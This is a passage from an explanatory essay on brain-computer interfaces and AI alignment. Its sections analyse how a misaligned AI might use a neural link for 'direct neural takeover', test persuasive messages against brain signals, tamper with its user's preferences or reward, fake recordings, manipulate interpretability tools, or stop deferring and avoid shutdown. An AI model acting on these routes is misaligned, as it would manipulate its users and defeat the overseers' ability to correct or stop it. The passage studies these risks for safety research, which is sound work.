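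The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Movement control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput, according to Xie and Alanwar's summary of the objection. But Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

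Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, has calculated how large the movement figure could be. It assumes 14 major groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, recorded 10 times a second. Describing the posture then takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This overstates the total by treating the joints as independent, but understates it by using very coarse positions.

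If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right, a BCI for steering a robot body could use much more than 10 bits per second. But judging an AI's plans involves deliberately reading them, noticing problems and choosing responses, and people don't do that with the circuits that control balance. The objection therefore does little to support Musk's argument.

It is harder to say whether the limit would still apply if people could bypass their hands and mouths. Caltech, Meister's university, said the study suggests that brains would still communicate at 10 bits per second through a neural interface. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. Jiang is more cautious, because all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. The brain might contain a faster stream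 of plans or meanings that is never expressed, but nobody has measured one.

Jiang gives some reasons to doubt that such a stream is thousands of times faster. The brain evolved to control a body, and its timing seems to fit the body's. Mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold over evolution, but their main rhythms have stayed at similar frequencies. Complicated behavior also doesn't need a fast stream of decisions. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses a few moves per second, while trained reflexes and the cube's mechanics handle the details. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on the stream's speed.

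### Bits of text and bits from electrodes

At one bit per character and five characters per word, a person who produces w words a minute transmits 5w / 60 bits per second. Typing at 40 words a minute therefore carries about 3.3 bits per second, and a speech decoder that produces 75 words a minute carries about 6.3. At 1.3 bits per letter, these rise to 4.3 and 8.1. An implant handles vastly more raw data:

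| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing at 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Decoded speech at 75 words a minute | 6.3 |
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Wireless output of Neuralink's implant | About 1 million |
| Raw recordings from its 1,024 channels | About 200 million |

The last two figures come from *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which also explains the gap between them. An implant must not warm the surrounding tissue by more than about 1 °C, which leaves roughly 10 milliwatts for the wireless link. Conventional links like Neuralink's need about 10 nanojoules per bit, so they can send only about a million bits per second. The implant therefore has to discard most of the detail in its recordings before sending them.

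In one sense, then, the megabit link that Musk predicted already exists, but it carries measurements of neurons, not the communication he had in mind. An implant that sent a million bits per second while its decoder produced 75 words a minute would transmit 160,000 bits for every bit of text.

Most of those bits don't encode anything the person is trying to say. Jiang distinguishes between an interface's capacity, the brain states a decoder can tell apart, and what a person can confirm and express. A decoder might detect a word while the person is still choosing among several, or an action the person is about to cancel. If it sends these out without checking, the output is faster but is no longer what the person meant to say. If it waits for confirmation, it can go only as fast as the person can decide.

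Recording more neurons can still make a decoder more accurate, because the activity that reveals a person's intention is noisy and spread across the brain, even if the intention itself changes slowly. Prediction can also reduce the number of choices a user has to make. Jiang therefore expects large early gains, with further gains harder to achieve. A rate of 75 words a minute would be a huge improvement for someone who cannot speak or type, but people who can do both already have faster ways to communicate.

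Some of the brain-computer interfaces that healthy people might use today are slower than ordinary input devices. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for the mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for the Brainfingers interface. Better hardware could close this gap, but the interface would have to become more than ten times faster to match a mouse.

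### Why a faster AI might cancel the gain

The blogger niplav argues in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that if an interface made people twice as fast at supervising AI, an AI that became twice as fast or twice as intelligent would cancel the advantage. A person at a keyboard can already do nearly everything that a person with a BCI could, such as give feedback or inspect a neural network. If none of these activities makes an AI safe, niplav argues, doing them faster won't help much.

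If the AI's speed doubles every d months, an interface that makes people k times faster offsets d × log₂ k months of the AI's progress. With a doubling every year, a threefold gain from 3.3 to 10 bits per second would offset about 19 months of progress, and a 100,000-fold gain from 10 bits per second to a megabit per second would offset almost 17 years. So niplav's objection is strong if people are limited to something like 10 bits per second of deliberate output, and much weaker if Musk's forecast is right.

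Even 19 months could be valuable if people used the time to make AI safer. But researchers who make AI more capable would use the same interfaces and might benefit just as much. niplav thinks BCIs would help safety on balance only if safety researchers got better access to them, or if they made people wiser as well as more intelligent. After collecting the arguments, niplav became somewhat more optimistic about BCI research but still preferred work on interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside AI models.

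Competition also creates pressure to remove people from a task once an AI is better at it than they are. Until then, improving the AI speeds up the human-AI team, but afterward the person holds the team back. Suppose an AI needs six seconds for a task and a person needs five minutes to check the result. Dropping the check would save 98% of the time. If a BCI halved the checking time, dropping the check would still save 96%, so a company under pressure would have almost as much reason to do it.

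Some companies might still keep a person to check the AI's work, because checks prevent expensive mistakes and governments can require them. But a modestly faster link would barely change the commercial pressure to remove that person. To reduce the pressure substantially, the link would have to bring the cost of human checking close to zero or let people contribute something the AI lacks.

Bostrom raised related doubts in *Superintelligence* about using implants to make people more intelligent. Brain surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and healthy people can get many of the same benefits from devices outside their bodies. The eyes already carry a great deal of data into the brain. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 million bits per second for the human retina. Bostrom argued that extracting meaning from data is the harder problem, and that an implant that only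 delivers data faster would not solve it. He also doubted that people could easily send one another thoughts, because each brain develops its own way of representing concepts.

As niplav points out, Bostrom was discussing whether BCIs could produce superintelligence, not whether they could help align it. Still, his argument about meaning applies to oversight. If an AI produces 10,000 words of plans a minute and its overseer reads 238 words a minute, the overseer can read only about 2% of them. Sending the words straight into the brain would help only if the overseer could also understand them faster.

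Some proposed implants would improve thinking itself. niplav suggests that such an implant might let people hold about 11 items in mind at once instead of about 7, or give them a more reliable long-term memory. An overseer with these abilities might notice contradictions that other people miss. Implants of this kind would answer Bostrom's point about meaning, but they are much harder to build than a fast data link.

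### What merging with an AI could mean

Musk compares merging with AI to the way parts of the brain already work together. In the Lex Fridman interview, he described the limbic system, the older, emotional part of the brain, as a "source of will" that the much smarter cortex spends most of its effort trying to satisfy. In his view, phones and computers already add a third layer, and AI could be a more powerful one that serves the same wants.

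This comparison is hopeful because it describes something intelligent serving something simpler. But the cortex and limbic system evolved together, in one body that lives or dies as a whole, and an AI has no such history with its user. niplav adds that a misaligned AI would be a competing agent with different goals, which is not a good description of the limbic system. Musk's example of what the limbic system wants was mostly sex and tasty food. Even if the comparison held, an AI that served wants like these might favor Ben's craving for cigarettes over his wish to quit.

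niplav complains that nobody has explained in enough detail what merging would involve, and considers several possibilities:

- People could rate possible outcomes through a BCI, and the AI would pursue those they rated highest. This is a version of value learning with a faster input.
- People could do the part of the thinking most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and leave the short-term planning to the AI. The AI would then have to wait for them.
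- People could directly override the AI's choice of actions. A misaligned AI would have a reason to remove this ability, because it could achieve more of its own goals without it.

niplav assumes that AI systems try to maximize some goal. A system with more limited ambitions might not resist being overridden, and a well-aligned one might welcome it. But in both cases the system's own motivations would be doing most of the work. The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar point in a comment that a reader quotes below niplav's post. Creating an aligned AI through a BCI "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with", he wrote, so the link would be superfluous.

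Supporters could reply that people would start by linking to weak systems and expand them gradually. The same discussion quotes a survey of responses to AI risk, in which Sotala and Yampolskiy say that a prosthetic extension with the same architecture as the brain might preserve a person's values as it grew. Connecting the brain to very different programs could change those values. Today's AI systems are not built like brains, so gradual merging would need either a different kind of AI or a way to check the person's values after every upgrade.

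Gradual growth would also change how much the person contributed. Hugo de Garis, whom the survey cites, argued that the computer could have so much more processing power than the brain that the combined mind would hardly differ from a pure AI. But the combined mind could still differ from a pure AI if the small human part set its goals, as Musk hopes, just as a steering wheel directs a car while contributing very little of its power. If the human part contributed little else, however, it would need protection from the rest of the system.

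*Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) suggests that very high bandwidth might erode the distinction between a person and a machine. Lawrence divides computing power by the rate of communication, and roughly estimates this ratio at 10 for a computer and 10¹⁶ for a human, who can share only a tiny fraction of what the brain works out. In his view, something able to share all its thoughts would arguably no longer be distinct from whatever received them, and "could be thought of as merely a sensor." On this argument, the limit that slows people's communication also protects their independence, and a person whose thoughts all flowed into an AI might become a source of data for it instead of a partner.

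### Quick vetoes and few bits

People may be able to stay in charge of an AI with a far lower data rate than its own. Choosing one of 1,000 plans takes about 10 bits, or one second at Zheng and Meister's rate, and stopping a plan takes one bit. A manager can direct a large organization with short instructions because the people in it already know much of what the manager wants. If an AI understood its user this well, a slow channel would be enough for most instructions, and if it didn't, the user might only need to stop it in time.

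This is the most promising case for Burns's idea of faster intervention. In 2024, Musk told an interviewer that someone with a Neuralink implant would outperform a professional gamer within a year or two because of faster reactions (Fortune, 2024). An implant can detect an intention to move before the hand moves, which might save about a tenth of a second. That could matter when a robot is about to hit someone. It would matter less if an AI were copying itself to another computer, because software can do a lot in a tenth of a second, and an automatic cutoff would be faster than any person.

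Most of the delay in human oversight comes before the overseer decides to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems, says that overseers need the authority, skills and willingness to intervene, a correct understanding of the situation, and an available intervention that addresses the risk. A BCI could shorten the last step, when the overseer carries out a decision, but saving a tenth of a second there makes no difference if it takes ten minutes to see that a plan is dangerous.

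A BCI might help earlier if it could detect surprise or a sense of error before the overseer was ready to act, but false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an AI's actions is harmful, and a detector responds to 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 1 alarm in 57 would be real. This might be acceptable if each alarm caused a short pause, but not if it shut down a hospital's computers. The detector would also miss any harm that the overseer failed to notice.

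Better ordinary interfaces could provide many of the same benefits. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that users have several ways to intervene with as little effort as possible, and that they always know how they and the system share control. It also suggests that a well-developed AI could propose interventions. Picking one of eight proposals takes only three bits, but the AI that wrote the list has determined what the user can easily choose. A misaligned AI could leave out the option that would stop it, so users would need a way to halt it that does not depend on its suggestions.

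Developers could also make an AI wait for approval before doing anything it cannot undo. The user could then take an hour to decide without losing control, even using only a keyboard. Waiting for approval would slow the AI down, and companies would be tempted to remove the step when competitors did.

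## The theoretical case that an interface would let an AI control its user

Making an AI wait for approval keeps people in charge only if the AI cannot change what they approve of. Critics of brain-computer interfaces think an interface would make such changes easier in three ways. Write access could let an AI alter brain activity directly. With read access, it could see how a person reacts to each message and keep adjusting its messages until one worked. And an AI trained on brain signals could learn that changing the person raises its score.

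An AI able to stimulate a brain and test messages on it would do so only if it had some reason to, and training on brain signals could give it a reason.

### Acting on the brain directly

niplav points out that connecting a misaligned AI to a person weakens a defense that people worried about such AI sometimes find reassuring, which is that it starts out confined to computers, without a body. A person can rent servers, order equipment and walk into a factory, so an AI with write access to someone's nervous system might use that person to run more copies of itself on better hardware. niplav calls this "direct neural takeover".

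One precaution would be to limit the AI to a few bits of information and one small region of the brain. niplav doubts this approach because it would make the link much less useful, and because the brain isn't built from separate modules, so a change in one place can spread to others. People also have some resistance to manipulation through speech, because they have had to deal with liars throughout their evolution, but they have never had to resist manipulation of their neurons.

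That difference matters for oversight. Someone who hears a bad argument can ask for evidence, sleep on it or talk to a friend. But if a current in the brain lowers their anxiety, they have no argument to examine, and may conclude that the plan on the screen is a good one.

niplav claims little knowledge of BCIs, and the full takeover scenario needs far more precise writing than anyone can do today. But an AI seeking approval wouldn't need to implant a belief or move anyone's limbs. Suppose an overseer normally catches 90% of dangerous plans, and a slightly calmer overseer catches 80%. Twice as many dangerous plans now get through, though the overseer still rejects most of them and feels in charge.

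niplav thinks this scenario would not be a concern if the AI could only read from the brain, except that the AI would learn about human psychology faster.

### Testing messages and watching the reaction

An AI that learns psychology more quickly can use what it learns through a screen or a loudspeaker. It shows the person a message, a decoder estimates the reaction, and the AI adjusts the next message. Websites already do this with clicks, but a click is a crude measure and most messages don't get one.

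A richer signal can greatly reduce the number of tries an AI needs to learn what persuades a user. Suppose a user agrees to one wording of a request 50% of the time and to another 55% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, an AI that only counted answers would need to try each wording about 1,560 times to find out reliably which was better. If a brain signal predicted agreement, and its average differed between the two wordings by half a standard deviation, about 63 tries of each would be enough, and an AI could fit those into a few days with a single user. These numbers are invented, and experiments would have to show whether any such signal exists.

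Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) discuss this risk for brain foundation models, which are AI models trained on large collections of brain recordings and then adapted to many tasks. They give the example of a paralyzed person whose interface guides a robotic arm by detecting both conscious intentions and the preparatory brain activity before them. The software could use the same access to steer the person's choices toward what benefits someone else, within milliseconds and before the person was aware of any influence. Two consumer sleep devices, the FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind headband, already monitor EEG and respond with sound, without an implant.

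Bhattacharjee and colleagues are especially concerned that users cannot see how software interprets their brain signals, and they would give the software legal duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. They also point out that decoders cannot read arbitrary thoughts without a cooperative user and a lot of training, and that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of stress or focus, which muscle movements easily disrupt.

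A rough estimate could still be useful to an AI that only needs to know whether the latest message was received better than the one before. More noise would require more attempts, though, giving the person more chances to notice. The person can also look away or take the headset off, and each message still has to reach them through their eyes or ears and persuade them after some thought. Reading reactions therefore gives an AI weaker control than stimulation would, but it needs only hardware that people can already buy.

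An AI could also manipulate overseers who inspect its internal workings. niplav imagines an AI that understands both human psychology and the tools researchers use to visualize its neural network. It might alter the network so that those tools seemed to show the AI suffering from a lack of freedom. This could happen without a BCI, but a BCI would let the AI check whether its overseer was starting to feel sorry for it.

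### Scoring well by changing the person

Preference tampering means raising measured human approval by changing the person instead of serving what the person wanted. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) summarizes an extreme version from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Programmers tell a very capable AI to make people smile, and it paralyzes their faces into a permanent grin. The programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. They then tell it to make people happy instead, so it puts electrodes in the pleasure centers of people's brains, leaving them in a permanent "bliss loop".

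The AI in this story might understand that nobody meant this. But its goal is to make people happy, so it would care about its programmers' intentions only when that helped it reach its goal. Critics such as Richard Loosemore reply that Bostrom is assuming a style of AI that nobody has to build. This is a fair objection to the story as a general forecast, but it is less reassuring about neural feedback, because developers would deliberately make a measurement of a brain state part of the score.

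In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) treat this as one case of reward tampering, in which an AI interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task. They say an AI has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause it and the event would increase its reward. They look for such goals by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and tracing every path from the AI's actions to its reward.

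The main example is a grid on which an AI should collect diamonds. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first, but the user corrects this if the AI walks past them. Two special squares on the grid change whether rocks and diamonds count as +1 or −1. An AI that only maximizes its reward will set both to +1 and then collect all the rocks and diamonds.

With neural feedback, some of those special squares would correspond to states of the user's brain. The AI could raise its score by giving an answer that helps the user and so produces the right brain signal, or by causing the signal directly. Everitt and colleagues mention a 1954 experiment in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center pressed a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat and sleep. An AI trained on the rats' pleasure would have had no reason to offer them food, because it could have stimulated the electrode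 instead.

An AI might also fake the brain recordings, much like the self-driving car in Everitt and colleagues' example, which finds a bug in its GPS and stops driving because it appears to have arrived. This would make the AI useless but wouldn't change the user. Developers would try to prevent it by protecting the data, but an AI that couldn't alter the recordings could still alter the person. Everitt and colleagues also don't expect isolation or encryption to stop sufficiently capable systems from tampering with the data.

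### Whose approval should count

Preventing preference tampering would be easier if developers could say exactly which changes to a person are bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to specify those changes. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change θ.

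In their example, an AI can recommend conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first and rates the first recommendation −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one +100. His ratings total −100 after one recommendation, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans at least three steps ahead, will always choose to convert him. His original self would have wanted the AI never to do this, even if he later came to like the theories.

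Carroll and colleagues prove that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers for a simple class of cases where the AI can permanently change someone from one state to another. If the person's average rating after the change can be higher than the highest average achievable without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

Frequent brain signals could shorten the time before an AI gains from changing its user's tastes. If a change lowers the AI's score by C points at first and then adds g points to each later reading, the AI makes up the loss after C/g readings. With a loss of 100 points and a gain of 0.1 per reading, that takes 1,000 readings. Someone who rates 20 answers a day would need 50 days to supply them, but a device that takes one reading a second would need less than 17 minutes. With such a device, an AI that maximized its score over an hour-long session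 could gain by changing the user's tastes at the start.

Donoso's proposal scores each answer separately, so it would not directly reward long campaigns of this kind. But Carroll and colleagues warn that short-sighted systems have their own problems. A system that ignores the future will keep choosing clickbait, because clickbait gets attention immediately and loses trust only later. And if people rate an answer only after reading it, the AI can gain by flattering them or hiding information within that single answer.

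The AI could instead judge everything by what the person wanted at the beginning. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the AI will keep him that way and pull him back if he begins to doubt. This approach can also push people into states they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. An AI that served only his original ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him, however miserable he became.

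Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve, and each either leaves room for harmful influence or risks making the AI too cautious to be useful. One of the most cautious lets the AI act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues also note that the same mathematics can describe influence that looks desirable. Bob's numbers could describe a patient with depression who dreads treatment, receives it, and is then glad. An AI that saw only the ratings could not distinguish curing this patient from converting Bob. This is a particular problem for BCIs because some people will want a device that changes how they feel.

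### Designs that remove the motive

Everitt and colleagues are more optimistic than Carroll and colleagues about how to build an AI that gains nothing from tampering. They address only that part of the problem and don't try to say which preferences are best.

One design has the AI judge possible futures by its current reward function instead of whatever function it will have later, so it gains nothing from making the later one easier to satisfy. But if the AI realizes that changing the function would alter its future behavior, it will protect the current one, even from a user who wants to correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the AI plan as if its reward function would never change. On the grid, this AI leaves the special squares alone, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds.

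The proof assumes that the reward function is private to the AI, meaning it affects the world only through the AI's actions. A computer program might meet this condition, but a living brain cannot, because a person's preferences also affect how they vote, spend money and approve plans. So if part of the reward function is in someone's brain, an AI could have a reason to change it to influence what that person does next, even if the change didn't directly increase the AI's reward.

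In a different design, the AI treats signals from the user as evidence about a fixed target, the user's real wants. Stimulating the user's pleasure centers would then be pointless, because the AI would know that it had caused the resulting signal. This works only if the developers correctly specify how signals relate to wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that one common way of specifying this assumes users are roughly rational, so it does not cover signals the AI has tampered with.

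This AI would also have an incentive to gather more evidence, possibly in unpleasant ways. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI that "forcefully interrogates the user". An AI with access to a BCI could do this without asking questions. If it were unsure whether Ben really wanted to quit smoking, it could repeatedly put cigarettes in front of him and record his brain activity.

The AI could instead work out what the user would have wanted if the AI had followed some fixed, harmless policy all along, and act on those preferences. It would then gain nothing by changing the user. But suppose Ben decides to quit smoking because the AI showed him a good article, which it would not have done under the harmless policy. The AI might disregard his decision and keep buying him cigarettes.

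### When better prediction ends deference

The danger described so far comes from an AI that benefits from changing people. An AI whose only goal is to help may also become a problem if it learns so much about its user that it stops asking for permission.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an AI would let a person switch it off. The AI can take an action without asking the person, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the AI off. The AI wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure what that is. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, because the person will block the action only when it is harmful. If the AI also thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is better, so the AI has a reason to keep its off switch.

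People make mistakes, however. Suppose an action gains the person 10 with probability p and otherwise loses them 20, and that the person misjudges it 5% of the time in either case. Then:

- acting at once is worth 10p − 20(1 − p)
- asking is worth 0.95 × 10p − 0.05 × 20(1 − p)

If p is 0.8, acting is worth 8 − 4 = 4 and asking is worth 7.6 − 0.2 = 7.4, so the AI asks. If brain data raise p to 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth about 9.4, so the AI acts without asking.

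| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 7.4 | Asks |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 8.5 | Asks |
| 0.97 | 9.1 | 9.2 | Asks |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.4 | Acts |

The change comes at about 97.4%, above which the AI expects to lose more from the person wrongly blocking good actions than it gains from the person catching bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned of a similar problem. In their model, the AI can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If there were other sources of information, they warned, the AI might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. Brain recordings would be one such source.

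Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI which defers to people because they know more about its goal would do even better to learn the goal by observing them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* compares such an AI to one whose instructions are in an envelope. The AI guesses that it should make paperclips, then switches to staples when someone says the envelope mentions them. Using a decoder good enough to read values would be like reading the instructions through the envelope. The AI would no longer need the person's advice, and it would ignore corrections even if it had misread the instructions.

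If the AI's estimate is right, this helps the user, who gets 9.7 instead of 9.4 and answers fewer questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to give an off switch to a toddler traveling alone to preschool. Few people would want their phone to ask permission before every action it estimated they were 99% likely to like.

If the AI is 99% sure when it should be 80% sure, it acts without asking. It estimates that the action is worth 9.7, but the action is really worth 4, which is less than the 7.4 the person would have got from being asked. The person also suffers the loss of 20 in one case out of five, instead of the one in a hundred that the AI estimates.

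By no longer asking, the AI also stops getting evidence that it is wrong. If its 99% estimate were correct, people would block about 6 of every 100 proposals, mostly by mistake. If the true figure were 80%, they would block 23, and an AI that kept asking would soon notice that something was wrong with its model. So it would make sense for a confident AI to keep asking about a random sample of its actions, even when each question seems not worth asking.

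A BCI might also make people better judges, for example by helping them hold more of a plan in mind. At a probability of 0.99, asking becomes worthwhile again once people's error rate falls below about 2%. So the effect on deference depends on whether the interface improves the AI's knowledge of the person faster than it improves the person's judgment. An alignment aid that only collects data improves only the AI's knowledge of the person.

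### A wrong model of the brain

An AI could be badly overconfident because it misunderstands what brain signals mean. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through an example of this kind of mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI tries to maximize a reward that only the human knows.

In Carey's example, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error and the AI values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. This leads to the −50 outcome 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5, which is larger than the maximum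 gain in this game.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, since the faulty AI has no reason to obey it. Perfect brain data about θ wouldn't help either. The AI would identify its situation exactly and still choose wrongly, because it draws the wrong conclusion from the information. This is a realistic worry for brain recordings, since developers have to assume which signals mean "good". Testing a decoder by giving water to a thirsty person would show whether it had good and bad completely reversed, but not whether it was right about thirst and wrong about, say, unease during moral decisions.

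*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, though it grants that some are more fragile than others. But an off switch is meant for when something else has gone wrong. Carey argues that the switch should depend on one small, carefully checked part of the system rather than on everything the AI believes about what people want.

Carey therefore considers an AI with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The rule works in the simple game, where it lets the person get an average of 0.9. It fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which someone can give the command. Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, the AI shuts down even when it's working properly. If the reward only matches what the AI would otherwise have expected to receive, the AI will still avoid those situations whenever doing so brings a slight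 benefit.

An AI that obeys every command could still avoid being shut down by keeping its overseer too content to order it, and a BCI could make that easier. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an analysis of what designers should require, covers this case with a separate condition that the AI must not try to prevent shutdown requests in the circumstances its designers specify. The paper allows the AI to encourage a shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

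*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a way to build in such conditions. It first proves that no single reward score can guarantee good shutdown behavior in every environment where an AI can set its own reward permanently high. A system trained on brain signals could do something similar if it could keep its user in permanent bliss. Nayebi therefore gives the AI five separate goals, ranked so that no amount of success at its task can make up for a failure to defer to people. In order, the goals are deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task.

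An AI built this way would keep asking its user even when it was 99% sure, because its deference would not come from uncertainty. The questions would sometimes annoy the user, and a little value would be lost whenever the AI was already right. But "deferring to people" would still need a definition that excludes deferring to someone whose judgment the AI has altered.

### Governments with access to citizens' brains

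People could also use interfaces to control one another, with AI as a tool. Rafferty (2021) argues that BCIs could help make totalitarian rule permanent, and classes them as an existential risk factor, something that makes humanity more likely to die out or permanently lose most of its potential.

The economist Bryan Caplan had already suggested in 2008 that brain scanning might help dictators stay in power. Rafferty expects scanning to work on people whom ordinary surveillance misses, such as an official who privately doubts the regime but says and does everything correctly. Rafferty thinks stimulation would be even more dangerous, because a state could punish a disloyal thought with pain as it occurred, or make its citizens unable to feel anger toward it. It could also implant devices in captured dissidents, who would then help find their friends. The government "need only turn up the dial"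 to keep crackdowns from provoking riots.

Regimes also fall to foreign enemies, but Rafferty thinks nuclear weapons could prevent this. Dictatorships would then never collapse, while democracies occasionally would, as they do now. Given enough time, every country would become a dictatorship, even without conquest.

A simple model shows why it matters whether unfree countries never become free or only rarely do. Suppose that in each century a fraction q of free countries lose their freedom and a fraction r of unfree countries gain it. The share of free countries settles at r / (q + r). If q is 10% and r is 30%, three-quarters of countries are free in the long run. If BCIs made liberation ten times rarer, cutting r to 3%, the share would fall to 23%. That would be terrible, but no country would stay unfree forever. Freedom would disappear entirely only if r fell to zero.

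Getting r to zero would be difficult. Nearly everyone would need a device, including the officers and officials most able to stage a coup. The devices would also have to attach particular emotions to particular ideas, which today's stimulators are far from able to do. The people who controlled the system could still quarrel over it or die without an agreed successor. Rafferty also lists defenses. An electromagnetic pulse might disable the implants in an area, because shielding them would also cut their connections. Hackers might shut them down. Laws and social stigma could limit non-medical devices, although governments often suspend protections in a crisis. Restricting exports would be hard, since the devices need no rare materials and other countries could copy consumer products.

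A much weaker version of the system could still do great harm. A regime could require its officials to wear cheap headsets that measure loyalty poorly, and many would avoid forbidden thoughts because they wouldn't know how inaccurate the headsets were.

A state would need AI to monitor a whole population's brain activity, because no human police force could do it. Rafferty imagines machine learning programs that scan state databases for hostile thoughts and respond at once. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and some refuse. Programs would be less likely to refuse. However, a misaligned AI that took over such a system would also control the population connected to it.

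### How much the replies settle

A device that cannot stimulate the brain cannot be used to take direct control of it. The safest version has no stimulating hardware, because software could make a recording electrode deliver current. Rafferty suggests that good non-invasive devices designed mainly for reading might satisfy consumers and reduce demand for implants, but adds that they might instead increase demand by showing people what is possible. Read-only devices would still let an AI test messages on people, supply a signal worth tampering with, and help a surveillance state.

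Supporters can also correctly say that an aligned AI would have no motive to control anyone, which would make even a device with write access much safer. But Shulman's objection to merging applies here if the BCI is supposed to do the aligning. The argument also depends on whom the AI is aligned with, since a system that faithfully served the company that sold the headset might steer the person wearing it.

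Recording people's brain activity before training the AI could help more than either reply. Developers would record people reading ordinary text or answers from older models, then train the new AI on the stored data. The AI could not change existing recordings, so it would gain nothing during training from changing the people recorded. It might still learn that flattery goes with high scores, and use it on other people later. Everitt and colleagues studied AI systems that learn while they act. They expected many of their results to carry over in some form to training on stored data, but left the details to later work. Storing data first would also give up the fast, continuous correction that makes a live link attractive to people like Burns.

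Finally, an AI can already influence people by talking to them, without a brain-computer interface. The influence an interface would add to persuasion by text is what matters, and it can't be estimated from theory alone.

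## Experiments that read preferences from brain activity

An AI could use brain recordings to learn someone's values, or to find out which messages influence them, only if the recordings contain a signal of what the person wants. Neuroscientists have looked for such a signal since the early 2000s. They mostly use fMRI to scan people looking at snacks, gambles or products, then compare the brain activity with what people choose.

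### A common signal of value

Economists often describe a choice as a comparison of subjective values, numbers that put very different things on one scale. If the brain computes such numbers, activity in some area should rise with them whatever the options are. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, searched for such areas in 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants. For each point in the brain, they calculated the share of studies that reported an effect within 10 mm. They then looked for areas where activity rose with value more consistently than it fell, both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and for both money and direct rewards such as juice.

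Two areas of about 4 cubic centimeters each passed every test. One is in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and the other is in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Donoso proposes taking his training signal from the same two regions. The review *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked what people would pay for snacks, trinkets and money.

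Bartra and colleagues measured where effects cluster, not how strong they are. Among the studies that found activity rising with value, 42% reported it near the peak of the cluster in the striatum and 23.5% near the peak in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Most of these results are averages over small groups, with a median of 17 people, so they don't show how well anyone could read one person's values. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, warn that mixing very different tasks may distort findings about which regions matter.

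The definition of value matters more for AI. Bartra and colleagues counted one outcome as more valuable than another if people would choose it over the other. By this definition, every morning that Ben buys a pack, he values a cigarette more than abstaining. Bartra and colleagues also left out experiments that gave people psychoactive drugs, so their map is a poor guide to cravings like his.

### Choices predicted from passive viewing

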